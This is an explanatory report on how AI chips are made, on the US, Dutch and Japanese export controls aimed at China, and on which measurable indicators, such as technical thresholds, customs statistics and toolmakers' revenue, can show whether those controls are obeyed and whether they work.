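# Checking limits on AI chips by measuring chip production: which indicators work and how far

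## How AI chips are made and what governments restrict

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, so the number a country can obtain limits the AI systems its firms can train and serve. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to AI chips, to the machines that make them and, later, to the memory they need. The Netherlands and Japan have added controls on the machines. Outsiders can partly check whether companies obey these restrictions, and whether the restrictions reduce Chinese output, by measuring the machines a country has bought, the silicon its factories can process and the working chips they produce. Most public estimates of this kind concern Ascend, the AI chip line of the Chinese company Huawei.

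### From wafer to finished chip

Production starts with a design. Nvidia designs its chips and pays Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. It held an estimated 80 to 95 per cent of the AI chip market around 2024, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the think tank IAPS. Huawei likewise relies on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, to make its chips. The designer tailors each chip to one process node, a generation of manufacturing technology such as "7 nm". The figure is a label rather than a measured length, since the finest metal lines on a 7 nm chip repeat roughly every 40 nm.

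A chip factory, or fab, builds chips on wafers, which are polished discs of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. For each layer of the circuit, machines deposit a film over the wafer and coat it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine, or scanner, then shines ultraviolet light onto the coating through a patterned plate. Developing the coating opens gaps in it, and an etching machine removes the material under the gaps. Other machines implant atoms that change the silicon's electrical properties, polish the surface flat, clean it and inspect it for defects. The fab repeats this cycle for the transistors and then for the wiring above them, which takes hundreds of steps in all. Because the machines treat the whole wafer at once, the industry states a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins to process.

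American and Japanese firms, including Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron, supply much of the equipment for deposition, etching and inspection. Lithography is even more concentrated. The Dutch company ASML makes every extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner, which uses light of 13.5 nm wavelength, and ships 90 per cent of deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion scanners, which send 193 nm light through a layer of water. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), an American Enterprise Institute report that argues for tighter controls, gives these shares. China has never received an EUV scanner but has bought many DUV immersion scanners. Its own candidate for an immersion scanner, from the Shanghai firm SMEE, had not been confirmed in production use as of spring 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

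### Working without EUV

The wavelength matters because it limits how fine a pattern one exposure can print. The textbook formula for the smallest half-pitch, which is half the distance at which lines repeat, is

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture expresses how wide a cone of light the lens accepts, and k₁ is a process factor that cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best DUV immersion scanners have an aperture of 1.35, so their floor is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nm. Lines can then repeat every 71 nm at best, too coarse for the 40 nm spacing of a 7 nm chip. A standard EUV scanner, with an aperture of 0.33, has a floor near 10 nm, and even with a realistic margin it prints the same layer in one exposure.

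A chipmaker without EUV therefore splits the pattern, a method called multi-patterning. It prints every second line at a spacing of 80 nm, which the DUV scanner can resolve, and then exposes the wafer again to print the lines in between. A related technique grows thin spacers along the edges of printed lines and uses them as the finer pattern. This takes fewer exposures but more deposition and etching, which is one reason why controls on scanners alone would leave a gap.

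The extra work takes time and spoils chips. Fedasiuk and Torres write that a modern 7 nm logic chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and that the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each on a DUV machine. They estimate that Chinese fabs spend one and a half to two times as many scanner hours on each wafer as TSMC does with EUV. Each added exposure must also line up with the earlier ones, and a small error can ruin the circuit. This lowers yield, the share of dies that work. They report that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's and has a yield as low as 20 per cent. They also note that SMIC was selling 7 nm chips in 2022 without any EUV scanners, so lacking EUV makes advanced chips more expensive but does not prevent a fab from making them.

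### Dies, memory and packaging

A finished wafer carries many copies of the same circuit. It usually goes to a separate plant, where machines cut it into individual pieces of silicon, called dies, and test them. "AI chip" here means the finished package, which may hold more than one logic die, and public estimates go wrong when they confuse the number of dies with the number of chips. Fedasiuk and Torres cite Huawei's target of 1.6 million logic dies for 2026. Huawei's Ascend 910C holds two logic dies, so that target would yield at most 800,000 chips if every die went into a 910C, and fewer after packaging losses.

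High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the logic dies and consists of stacks of memory dies joined by vertical connections through the silicon. Almost all data-centre AI chips use HBM because a fast processor without fast memory spends much of its time waiting for data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. The main Chinese candidate to make HBM is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's largest maker of ordinary working memory.

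The last stage is advanced packaging. TSMC's version, CoWoS, mounts the logic die and the memory stacks on an interposer, a thin base full of wiring that lets them exchange data quickly. An Nvidia H100 has six stacks around its logic die, although most versions ship with only five switched on. The packager then tests the assembled chip at extreme temperatures and voltages. China is much closer to self-sufficiency at this stage than in the earlier ones. According to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, Chinese toolmakers have matched foreign equipment for packaging and testing, while Chinese fabs still depend on stockpiled imports for lithography.

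In the first half of 2026, TSMC shipped about 8.5 million wafers at an average price of $8,940, and SMIC shipped the equivalent of 2.4 million at $2,174, according to *是时候重估中芯国际了* ("Time to revalue SMIC") by the Chinese business columnist Eastland (2026). SMIC's average price is lower because much of its output uses older, cheaper technology. Eastland puts SMIC and CXMT at about 300,000 wafers of 300 mm a month each, tied for the most in the Chinese industry, and reports that SMIC makes the Ascend 910C on N+2, its 7 nm-class process. SMIC does not publish its revenue from AI chips separately, so its accounts cannot show how many of those wafers become Ascends.

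### The restrictions from 2019 to 2025

Controls on the most advanced chipmaking machines came first. In 2019 the US government persuaded the Dutch government to block sales of EUV scanners to China, and the block has held. The broad American controls date from 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, announced them. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) set out licence requirements for high-performance chips and certain chipmaking equipment. Exporters also needed a licence to supply any Chinese fab working beyond set technical thresholds for logic or memory. BIS would presume denial for Chinese-owned fabs and review applications for foreign-owned fabs in China case by case. To prevent stockpiling, BIS put the rule into force before the public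 comment period had ended, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2024), a review by the US government's auditor.

Much of the chip industry lies outside the United States. The US government restricts it partly through the foreign direct product rule, which can require a US licence for foreign goods made with American technology, software or tools. It also persuades other governments to adopt their own controls. Japan added 23 categories of equipment to its control list on 23 July 2023, after talks with the United States and the Netherlands. Deloitte's *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Technology* (2023) notes that the list names no target country and covers equipment ranging from cleaning and deposition to lithography and testing.

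The Netherlands began requiring export licences for deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines on 1 September 2023 and extended the requirement to more models on 7 September 2024 (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). The first version covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion scanners. The second added the older 1970i and 1980i, for which ASML had until then applied to the US government for export licences (ASML, 2024). The Netherlands added some measuring and inspection equipment on 1 April 2025 (Government of the Netherlands, *Klever*, 2025).

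The United States revised its own rules several times in the meantime. In October 2023 it adjusted the definition of a restricted chip, extended licensing to more countries to stop buyers rerouting orders, and restricted more types of equipment. In April 2024 it issued corrections and clarifications. A larger package on 2 December 2024 restricted 24 more types of equipment and three types of software tool, and made 140 additions to the Entity List, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). US suppliers need a licence to serve organisations on that list. In January 2025 the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out further checks for contract chipmakers and packagers that handle advanced chips.

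The December package also introduced the control on HBM. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM. BIS set the threshold low enough to cover every stack then in production, and license applications for buyers headquartered in China face a presumption of denial. The control applies to HBM shipped separately. Once a packager mounts HBM beside a processor, the rules for the finished chip apply instead, so HBM can still legally cross a border inside a chip that falls below the limits.

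Most of these measures require a licence rather than ban sales, and many depend on the buyer and the purpose. Chinese firms not on any list could keep buying capable scanners for officially older production lines. Fedasiuk and Torres report that Chinese entities accounted for 70 per cent of ASML's DUV immersion sales in 2024. A scanner in a Chinese fab today may therefore have arrived legally, even if the fab now uses it to make Ascend dies.

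### The position in December 2026

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, written in mid-2026, found no substantive update to American equipment controls since December 2024 and identified servicing as a major gap. American toolmakers are not allowed to maintain machines in advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are, even where their home governments would no longer license the sale of the same machines. This servicing keeps existing capacity running, because DUV immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, according to Fedasiuk and Torres.

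The US loosened and then tightened its policy on finished chips. The Trump administration allowed case-by-case sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind its Blackwell line, but Nvidia has since said it has stopped these sales. Chinese companies had also been renting restricted chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a new US rule has required a licence to supply chips to any data centre that will give such companies significant computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at the power of about 750 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the rule also makes it harder for fabs and packagers to clear advanced chips from designers that the US government has not approved.

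Even a perfect count of the chips made in China would miss the computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad and the chips they import or smuggle. If the November rule works, domestic production will matter more. Eastland expects the rule to speed the switch to Chinese chips, and SMIC is already running at 97.3 per cent of capacity.

Congress may soon go further with the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026 that would bar exports of DUV immersion scanners to all of China and write restrictions on SMIC, CXMT, Huawei and two other Chinese chipmakers into statute. It would give allied governments 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before the United States imposes its own on their companies. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed approved attaching the bill to the annual defence act, according to Maggie Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia,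 chip sales*. Congress has not yet passed that act, though it has passed one every year for half a century. An earlier text of the bill would have forbidden foreign toolmakers to maintain restricted machines, but negotiators softened this to a requirement for US permission. The Netherlands opposes the bill, and Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting by the Chinese state agency Xinhua.

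All these measures restrict trade. Some proposed international agreements on AI would instead limit or monitor chip production wherever it takes place, including in the countries that now impose export controls. No such agreement is in force.

### Why verifiers look at production

Unlike a trained AI model, which is a file that anyone who holds it can copy, chips are physical goods, and making them takes rare machines in large buildings. A new fab costs $10–20 billion, by IAPS's estimate, and equipment accounts for 70 to 80 per cent of that. A single machine costs from $5–10 million to nearly $400 million for an EUV scanner. Purchases on that scale show up in suppliers' accounts and in customs data. Analysts have few companies to follow, because there is only one maker of EUV scanners, three large makers of HBM and very few fabs able to make advanced logic. Engineers can also examine the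 chips themselves in a laboratory to work out who made them.

Access is the weak point inside China, where US officials need the state's permission to inspect a site. When a commenter warned the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that a Chinese fab might quietly resell its production line to a military supplier, BIS answered in part, in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), that equipment exporters typically keep staff on site to help run the machines. Those engineers are among the few outsiders who regularly see the scanners at work. If tighter servicing rules force them to leave, Chinese fabs will have more trouble keeping their scanners running, and foreign governments will know less about how the scanners are used.

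## Stating what a breach would look like and choosing what to measure

Before measuring anything, an analyst has to define a breach by writing down who would have done what, for whom, and after which date. For example, evidence could prove or disprove the claim that "ASML shipped an NXT:2000i scanner to China after 1 September 2023 without a Dutch licence". To test it, the analyst would count scanners by model and delivery date. "China is getting advanced chips" would not work as a definition, because no rule forbids it in those terms.

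The table does this for four kinds of restriction. Three are trade bans that exist in some form today. The fourth, a production cap, is only a proposal, so its row describes what such an agreement would probably contain.

| Restriction | Who must obey | What would breach it | Quantity that would reveal a breach | Who can see that quantity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on selling equipment | Toolmakers, their subsidiaries and resellers | Shipping a controlled machine without a licence, or supplying a fab or company that the rules exclude | Machines delivered, by model, date and receiving plant | The toolmaker, customs and the licensing office see single machines; outsiders see sales and trade totals |
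| Ban on making or selling chips for a listed buyer | Contract chipmakers, packagers, chip designers and distributors | Making or shipping restricted chips for the buyer or its front company | Dies from that chipmaker in the buyer's products, beyond what the buyer had stockpiled legally | The chipmaker, from its orders; a laboratory that opens the products |
| Ban on selling HBM | Memory makers and distributors | Shipping controlled stacks to a Chinese buyer without a licence | Foreign stacks in Chinese AI chips, beyond legal stockpiles | Memory makers and customs in part; a laboratory that opens the chips |
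| Agreed cap on production | The states that sign, and fabs on their territory | Making more than the agreed amount in the agreed period | Total output of AI chips, or of wafers on the relevant process | Fab operators, and inspectors if the agreement admits them; outsiders can only estimate |

A single shipment can breach any of the trade bans, so one well-documented case is enough to prove a violation, but such a case is hard to find in aggregate figures. In the largest recent example, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for illegally exporting chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List. The Hans India's *US vows tougher export control enforcement* quotes David Peters, the head of export enforcement at BIS, who called the sum the statutory maximum. That maximum is twice the value of the illegal transactions, so the equipment was worth about $126 million. At the $5–10 million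 that IAPS gives for the cheaper machines, this would be 13 to 25 of them. ASML alone sold nearly $12 billion of equipment to China in 2024, according to Fedasiuk and Torres. The illegal Applied Materials exports equal about 1 per cent of that, too little to notice in national totals. Sales figures can therefore reveal that an equipment ban is failing on a large scale, but not confirm that every company has obeyed it.

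Bans on a named buyer have a different weakness, which is that the buyer can act through other companies. IAPS reports that Huawei has used sprawling networks of affiliated companies to get round controls on buyers. A useful description of a breach therefore has to include firms acting for Huawei, and the analyst has to find out who they are. In contract chipmaking, BIS now requires fabs and packagers anywhere to have a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized", as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A fab can check whether a customer has one of those two statuses more easily than it can prove that the customer has no tie to Huawei.

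For HBM, the date matters most. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it issued its rule on 2 December 2024 but gave exporters until 31 December to comply with the HBM provisions. A Korean stack inside a Chinese AI chip sold in 2026 does not by itself prove a breach, since the chip's maker could have bought the stack before the deadline. To show a breach, the analyst needs either evidence that the stack was made after the deadline or a count of stacks too large to have come from any plausible stockpile. Huawei faces stricter rules. It has been on the Entity List since 2019, according to Tom's Hardware, and since 2020 US rules have required a licence to supply it with foreign-made chips produced using American technology. Even an older Korean stack in a Huawei Ascend chip may therefore point to a breach of those earlier rules.

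Licences complicate all three trade bans because a shipment that looks illegal may be licensed, and outsiders rarely see licences or their conditions. GAO, the US government's auditor, reported in 2025 that BIS had sometimes removed conditions it had agreed with other agencies without consulting those agencies. An outsider who finds a restricted machine in a Chinese fab has a strong lead, but only the licensing office can say whether the sale was a breach.

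A production cap would need a unit. If it counted chips, a producer could put more silicon in each package, as Huawei does with the Ascend 910C, which has two logic dies. Counting H100-equivalents, which weight chips by their rated speed, would close that loophole but make the cap depend on the ratings. Wafer starts are the easiest unit for an inspector to observe, but a fab that raised its yield from 20 to 40 per cent would double its output of working dies without starting more wafers.

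### Obeying a rule and achieving its aim

Compliance is whether those bound by a rule obey it, and effect is whether the rule reduces what it was meant to reduce. One can occur without the other, but people often mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

Suppose ASML sold a DUV immersion scanner to a Chinese company in 2022, when the sale needed no licence, and the company now uses it to print 7 nm dies. The later use does not make the sale a breach. Growing output of such dies is still evidence that the equipment controls are not working well, because BIS wrote them to limit China's ability to make advanced chips. An analyst would be wrong to report that output as cheating, or to report that the controls work because every exporter complied.

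Further facts could turn the same case into a breach. American rules also restrict equipment according to its use, so a breach can depend on what the seller knew. The United States claims authority over chips that foreign fabs make with American technology for certain listed companies, so it can also depend on who receives the dies. Proving either kind of breach requires evidence about people and contracts, which a count of 7 nm wafers does not provide.

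Companies can also weaken a rule while complying with it. After the first chip controls of October 2022, some designers cut their chips' performance to just below the limits so they could keep selling them without a licence. BIS and an industry association described this to GAO, which published its full review, *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, in December 2024. These sales still gave Chinese customers chips only slightly slower than the restricted ones.

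Measuring the effect of controls requires an estimate of what China would have produced without them. IAPS expects China to make 1 to 2 per cent as many AI chips as US companies in 2026, and it calls the equipment controls highly effective. Fedasiuk and Torres use a similar figure but warn that China is narrowing the gap faster than policymakers expected. Low output relative to US companies is consistent with effective controls, but it does not show how much the controls reduced China's production.

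The aim must also be definite. According to GAO, the US National Security Advisor said in September 2022 that the country would no longer try to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies and would instead keep as large a lead as possible. A lead is measured as a ratio, while a limit on China's production capacity is measured as an amount. If Chinese output doubled from 1 unit to 2 while American output tripled from 50 to 150, China's output would fall from 2 per cent of the American figure to 1.3 per cent. The controls would look successful if the aim were to keep a large lead, but unsuccessful if it were to limit China's capacity.

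### The numbers in the rules

US rules define many restricted goods by technical thresholds that an analyst can use directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote entry 3A090, which covers AI chips, to use two quantities, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies made on an advanced process.

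PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* lists the threshold values. They combine into two categories:

- The stricter category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 together with a density of at least 5.92.
- A second category covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

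A chip that performs 200 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 200 × 16 = 3,200, below the main limit of 4,800. If its die measures 400 mm², its density is 8, which still puts it in the stricter category. With an 800 mm² die, its density would be 4 and it would fall into the second category. The density limit covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. An H100 performs roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the main limit. The November 2026 rule on remote access also uses TPP. Morrison Foerster put its threshold at a total of 12,000,000 for a data centre or a group of linked ones.

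Outsiders can check both a chip's speed and its die area fairly well. Companies usually publish the speed of chips they want to sell, and anyone who obtains a chip can test it, although it may be faster than the test shows. To check die area, they have to open the package and measure the die.

Equipment controls depend instead on the definition of an "advanced-node" chip. For logic chips, this means a process node of 16/14 nm or less, or any transistor that is not planar, according to Holland & Knight (2024). The node criterion is hard to enforce because, as GAO notes, no industry standard governs how companies assign recent node labels. The transistor criterion can be checked with an electron microscope, because the silicon channel in a non-planar transistor stands up from the surface like a fin and is visible in cross-section. The definition also covers storage memory with at least 128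 layers and working memory with cells smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres (a square about 44 nm on each side). A laboratory can count the layers and measure the cells, but it then has to establish which fab made the chip, because the equipment rules apply to the place of production.

The limits on transistor count apply to fabs and packagers. A January 2025 rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) requires these firms to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in the stricter category and is meant for data centres, unless they can show otherwise. One way is to attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For some chips, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has since left some foreign designers with fewer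 ways to overcome the presumption. An outsider can roughly check an attestation by multiplying die area by the transistor density of the process. A 7 nm-class process fits about 90 million transistors per square millimetre, so 30 billion would need about 330 mm² of silicon. An attestation of 28 billion for a package with 600 mm² of such dies would deserve a closer look.

For HBM, the threshold is a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, a generation in use since 2022, has a bandwidth of up to 819 gigabytes per second and a footprint of 110 to 120 mm², so its density is about 7. Ordinary HBM is so far above the threshold that an analyst seldom needs precise measurements and can concentrate on who made the stack and when.

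Scanner overlay is the hardest threshold to check. Overlay is how accurately a scanner places one layer on top of the last. If features in two layers overlap too little, electrical resistance rises and the chip runs slower and uses more energy, as ASML's Bart Paarhuis explained to the journalist René Raaijmakers. This accuracy matters even more in multi-patterning. A separate instrument measures the error after exposure, and the simplest test prints both layers on the same scanner, according to ChinaTalk. American rules use a test of this kind, called dedicated chuck overlay, in which both layers also use the same wafer holder. In its October 2023 equipment rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) set one limit at 1.50 nm and created a second band from there up to 2.4 nm.

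Outsiders can look up a machine's advertised overlay, but regulators may use a different figure. A trade notice, *EUV Lithography System* (2015), gave 1.2 nm for ASML's NXT:1980Di. That would put the machine under the stricter limit, but the Netherlands left the 1980i off its first list in 2023 and added it a year later. One possible reason is that the rule concerns the maximum error, while the notice may have given a typical one. After delivery, only the fab and the toolmaker can measure overlay, and Fedasiuk and Torres report that Chinese firms have upgraded scanners they bought legally. In practice, an outsider has to identify the model and accept that a particular machine may perform better than its original specification.

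### Controlling a tool by what it can do

Many equipment controls depend on what the buyer intends to make. Fedasiuk and Torres argue that this lets Chinese firms buy scanners for older chips and then use them for advanced ones. They want regulators to control every scanner that could make near-frontier chips, and to identify those scanners by measurable properties such as wavelength, lens aperture, overlay and immersion. BIS would no longer have to prove that an exporter or importer knew about a forbidden use. They say some DUV scanners would remain exportable.

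A countrywide rule based on what a machine can do would also be easier to verify. To check a declared use, someone has to watch a machine inside a Chinese fab for years, and the seller has to know which fabs are advanced. Exporters asked BIS to name those fabs publicly, and in December 2024 BIS responded by adding companies to the Entity List. Under a countrywide rule, the breach is the arrival in China of a covered scanner without a licence, whoever bought it, which both customs officers and the manufacturer can see.

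The MATCH Act would partly adopt this approach through its countrywide ban on DUV immersion scanners. The committee text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also seeks controls by allied countries on sales to "key" chip facilities. Those controls would still require someone to identify the facilities and track what reaches them.

The main objection is that China could buy restricted components through other countries and assemble the scanners itself. Fedasiuk and Torres accept that this risk is real, but reply that BIS already deals with similar evasion, that governments can extend the controls to vital components, and that assembling a scanner from parts is far slower than buying one. Their reply is persuasive about how many extra scanners China could obtain, but less persuasive about verification. Chinese fabs also need spare parts for the hundreds of scanners they own legally, and inspecting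 a shipment of parts does not show which kind of machine they will be used in. A capability rule would also not affect the scanners already in China, so output could keep growing even if China complied fully.

### Choosing an indicator

An indicator is an observable quantity from which an analyst infers compliance or effect. Six tests help in choosing one. The first is *validity*, which is whether the indicator tracks what is being restricted and little else. Shipments of Ascend chips, for example, can be a poor measure of Chinese manufacturing. Fedasiuk and Torres write that most of the 800,000 or so reported for 2025 used TSMC silicon that Huawei had stockpiled, so counting them all as SMIC's output would greatly overstate what Chinese fabs could produce.

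The next two tests are practical. *Visibility* is whether the analyst can obtain the figure. The number of wafers SMIC starts each month on its 7 nm-class process would be an excellent indicator, but SMIC does not publish it. *Timeliness* is whether the figure arrives while it can still affect a decision. Scanner deliveries give early warning because a fab needs time to install the machines and start production. A laboratory can open a chip only after obtaining a finished one, which may be too late for a cap that runs from January to December.

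Whether an estimate has enough *precision* depends on the limit as well as the measurement. If an analyst estimates output at 1.2 million chips, give or take 30 per cent, the true figure could be anywhere from 840,000 to 1.56 million. That range shows that a producer has broken a cap of 500,000, but not whether it has broken a cap of 1 million.

*Independence* is whether the figure comes from someone other than the party under scrutiny. Huawei's production targets fail this test, and the company might exaggerate them to reassure customers or understate them to avoid tighter controls. ASML's accounts are more independent as evidence about Chinese fabs, but they are self-reported when the question is whether ASML has obeyed the rules. The last test is *resistance to manipulation*, or how hard it would be to falsify the indicator. Renaming a process is easy, but changing the shape of its transistors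 means redesigning the process, and a firm that did so to avoid detection would probably make worse chips.

No indicator is good on all six criteria. Scanner sales are visible and come early, but they have limited validity because the same machine can make 28 nm chips for cars or 7 nm chips for Huawei. Microscopy can distinguish those chips, but it covers only a few samples and doesn't measure total production.

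### What Congress and US auditors have asked for

Official evidence on whether the controls work is thin. US senators asked GAO to study the effectiveness of the October 2022 rule by 1 December 2024, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Senators Request GAO Report on Effectiveness of Export Controls on Semiconductors*. GAO published its review on 2 December. It described how BIS wrote the rules and how companies were coping with them, but stated that it had not assessed whether the rules achieved their objectives.

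GAO's review has some evidence on compliance, but nearly all of it comes from BIS and the companies it regulates. GAO analysed 145 public comments and interviewed four companies, two industry associations and one outside lawyer. BIS officials told GAO that companies were generally complying, citing licence applications submitted in line with the rules. Smugglers do not apply for licences, so applications cannot measure the amount of illegal trade. GAO announced two further reports, one on how BIS enforces the chip controls.

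BIS's own statistics mostly measure its activity. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports 1,840 checks on buyers and uses in fiscal 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment. Penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The increase could reflect more violations, better detection or a few large cases, and the totals do not separate these. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined whether BIS had done its post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong on time and held violators to account. It concluded in June that BIS had not taken adequate action to enforce the controls there.

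A bill in Congress would require the missing assessment of effect. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026), numbered H.R. 8287, would give the State Department's intelligence bureau 360 days to report on every US control on chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. For each control the bureau would have to state the original aim, say whether allies had adopted it, and judge whether it was still achieving its national security objective. It would also have to provide evidence, quantitative as far as practicable, on several kinds of impact:

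- China's ability to develop, make and acquire advanced chips
- its military, intelligence and surveillance capabilities
- its AI capabilities, including computing capacity and how much people use its models
- the revenue and market share of Chinese and American chip companies, and whether any lost American sales went to allied or Chinese firms

The bureau would have to consider whether comparable foreign goods had undermined each control, and list any controls that had failed to constrain China while disproportionately harming American industry. The main report would be public, with a classified annex if necessary.

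These requirements come close to a proper test of the controls' effect, since they tie each control to its stated purpose. The text as introduced does not specify how to estimate what China would have produced without the controls, or which unit to use for computing capacity, so two honest analysts could still reach different conclusions. It also calls for recommendations on compliance and smuggling, but not for an estimate of how often companies break the rules.

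The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43–0 on 22 April 2026, a week after the bill was introduced, according to LegiList's *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026). AIP's page on the bill (2026) listed no further action as of June. Even if Congress passed it this month with the deadline unchanged, the report would not be due until about the end of 2027.

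## Tracking sales of chipmaking equipment

A chipmaker has to buy machines before it can make more chips, and China still imports most of its advanced machines. Customs offices record a machine when it leaves one country and enters another, its manufacturer counts the sale as revenue, and a licensing office may have ruled on the export. These records differ in what they cover and in how soon outsiders can see them.

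| Record | What it shows | When it appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Importing country's customs statistics | Value, and often number, of machines arriving, by country of origin | Monthly; about three weeks after the month ends in China |
| Exporting country's customs statistics | Value of machines leaving for a stated destination | Monthly; about five weeks after the month ends in the United States |
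| Toolmakers' accounts | Revenue by region, often including servicing | Quarterly or yearly, a few weeks after the period ends |
| Licence records | Applications, decisions and named buyers | Irregularly, often years later, through legislatures or auditors |

### Customs statistics

Customs offices classify goods with the Harmonized System, a list of tariff codes whose first six digits are the same in nearly all countries. Code 8486.20 covers machines for making chips, and 8486.90 covers their parts. China adds two digits that separate lithography from etching and deposition. No code specifies the process node, so a scanner for 7 nm dies and one for car chips can have the same code. If the statistics also include the number of machines, an analyst can calculate the average price. For example, ten lithography machines worth $600 million cost $60 million each on average, which suggests immersion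 scanners rather than cheaper, older models, unless that month's imports included both.

Each sale across a border should appear in two countries' statistics, and comparing them can reveal indirect routes. Suppose Dutch records show $500 million of equipment leaving for China in a quarter, while Chinese records show $600 million from the Netherlands. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which might explain $20 million of the gap, and machines already in transit might explain some of the rest. If the gap persists, some Dutch machines are probably reaching China through another country, because importers generally record the country of origin, while exporters record the destination. That would justify examining the other country's trade, but it would not prove smuggling.

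Customs figures can fall far short of actual sales, as they do for American chipmaking equipment sold to China. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a think-tank study by Gregory Allen, divided the three largest US toolmakers' equipment sales to China by all US exports of chipmaking machinery to China. The ratio was 1.1 in 2016, 1.5 in 2020 and 3.1 in 2024, when less than a third of the sales appeared in US export records. Industry sources told CSIS that much of the change began as a legal way around controls that applied only to goods leaving the US. KLA's chief executive told investors in 2020 that the company had factories in California, Israel and Singapore, and that a new US rule would affect the tools from California.

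Chinese customs data show the same shift. Imports of chipmaking equipment directly from the United States fell by more than 34 per cent in 2025 to about $2 billion, the lowest since 2017, according to *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, a Nikkei Asia analysis republished by KrASIA. Imports from Singapore rose by more than 17 per cent to $5.7 billion, and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion. Charles Shi of the investment bank Needham attributed the increase mainly to American toolmakers expanding their factories in the region, though the Malaysian figure on its own might suggest smuggling.

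Whether such a shipment is legal depends on its date. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) wrote in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* in October 2024 that Lam Research could not send a certain etching chamber from its US factories to an advanced Chinese fab, but could legally send the same chamber from Malaysia if no US persons took part. Two months later the United States extended its rules to many tools made in third countries, including Malaysia, but exempted the Netherlands and Japan. A previously lawful route could therefore come to need a licence with no change in the tariff code.

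### Toolmakers' accounts

A toolmaker's revenue from China includes sales of machines from all its factories, so moving production to Malaysia does not hide those sales. The figures below for the American firms come from the Tom's Hardware article *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*.

| Company and period | Revenue from China | Share of total | Share a year earlier |
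| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applied Materials, fiscal 2025 | $8.53 billion | 30% | 37% |
| Lam Research, fiscal 2025 | $6.21 billion | 34% | 42% |
| KLA, fiscal 2025 | $4.01 billion | 33% | 43% |

Applied, Lam and KLA together had almost $19 billion in revenue from China. Chinese imports from the United States, Singapore and Malaysia come to only $11.1 billion, even though they include other companies' machines. Servicing probably accounts for some of the difference, since it brings in revenue without a machine crossing the border. KLA's factory in Israel probably accounts for some more, since imports from those three countries exclude what it ships. The periods don't match either, because Lam's and KLA's fiscal years end in June and Applied's ends in October, so the combined revenue figure spans sixteen months. KrASIA puts China at more than 40 per cent of Tokyo Electron's revenue in fiscal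 2025, which ended in March 2025.

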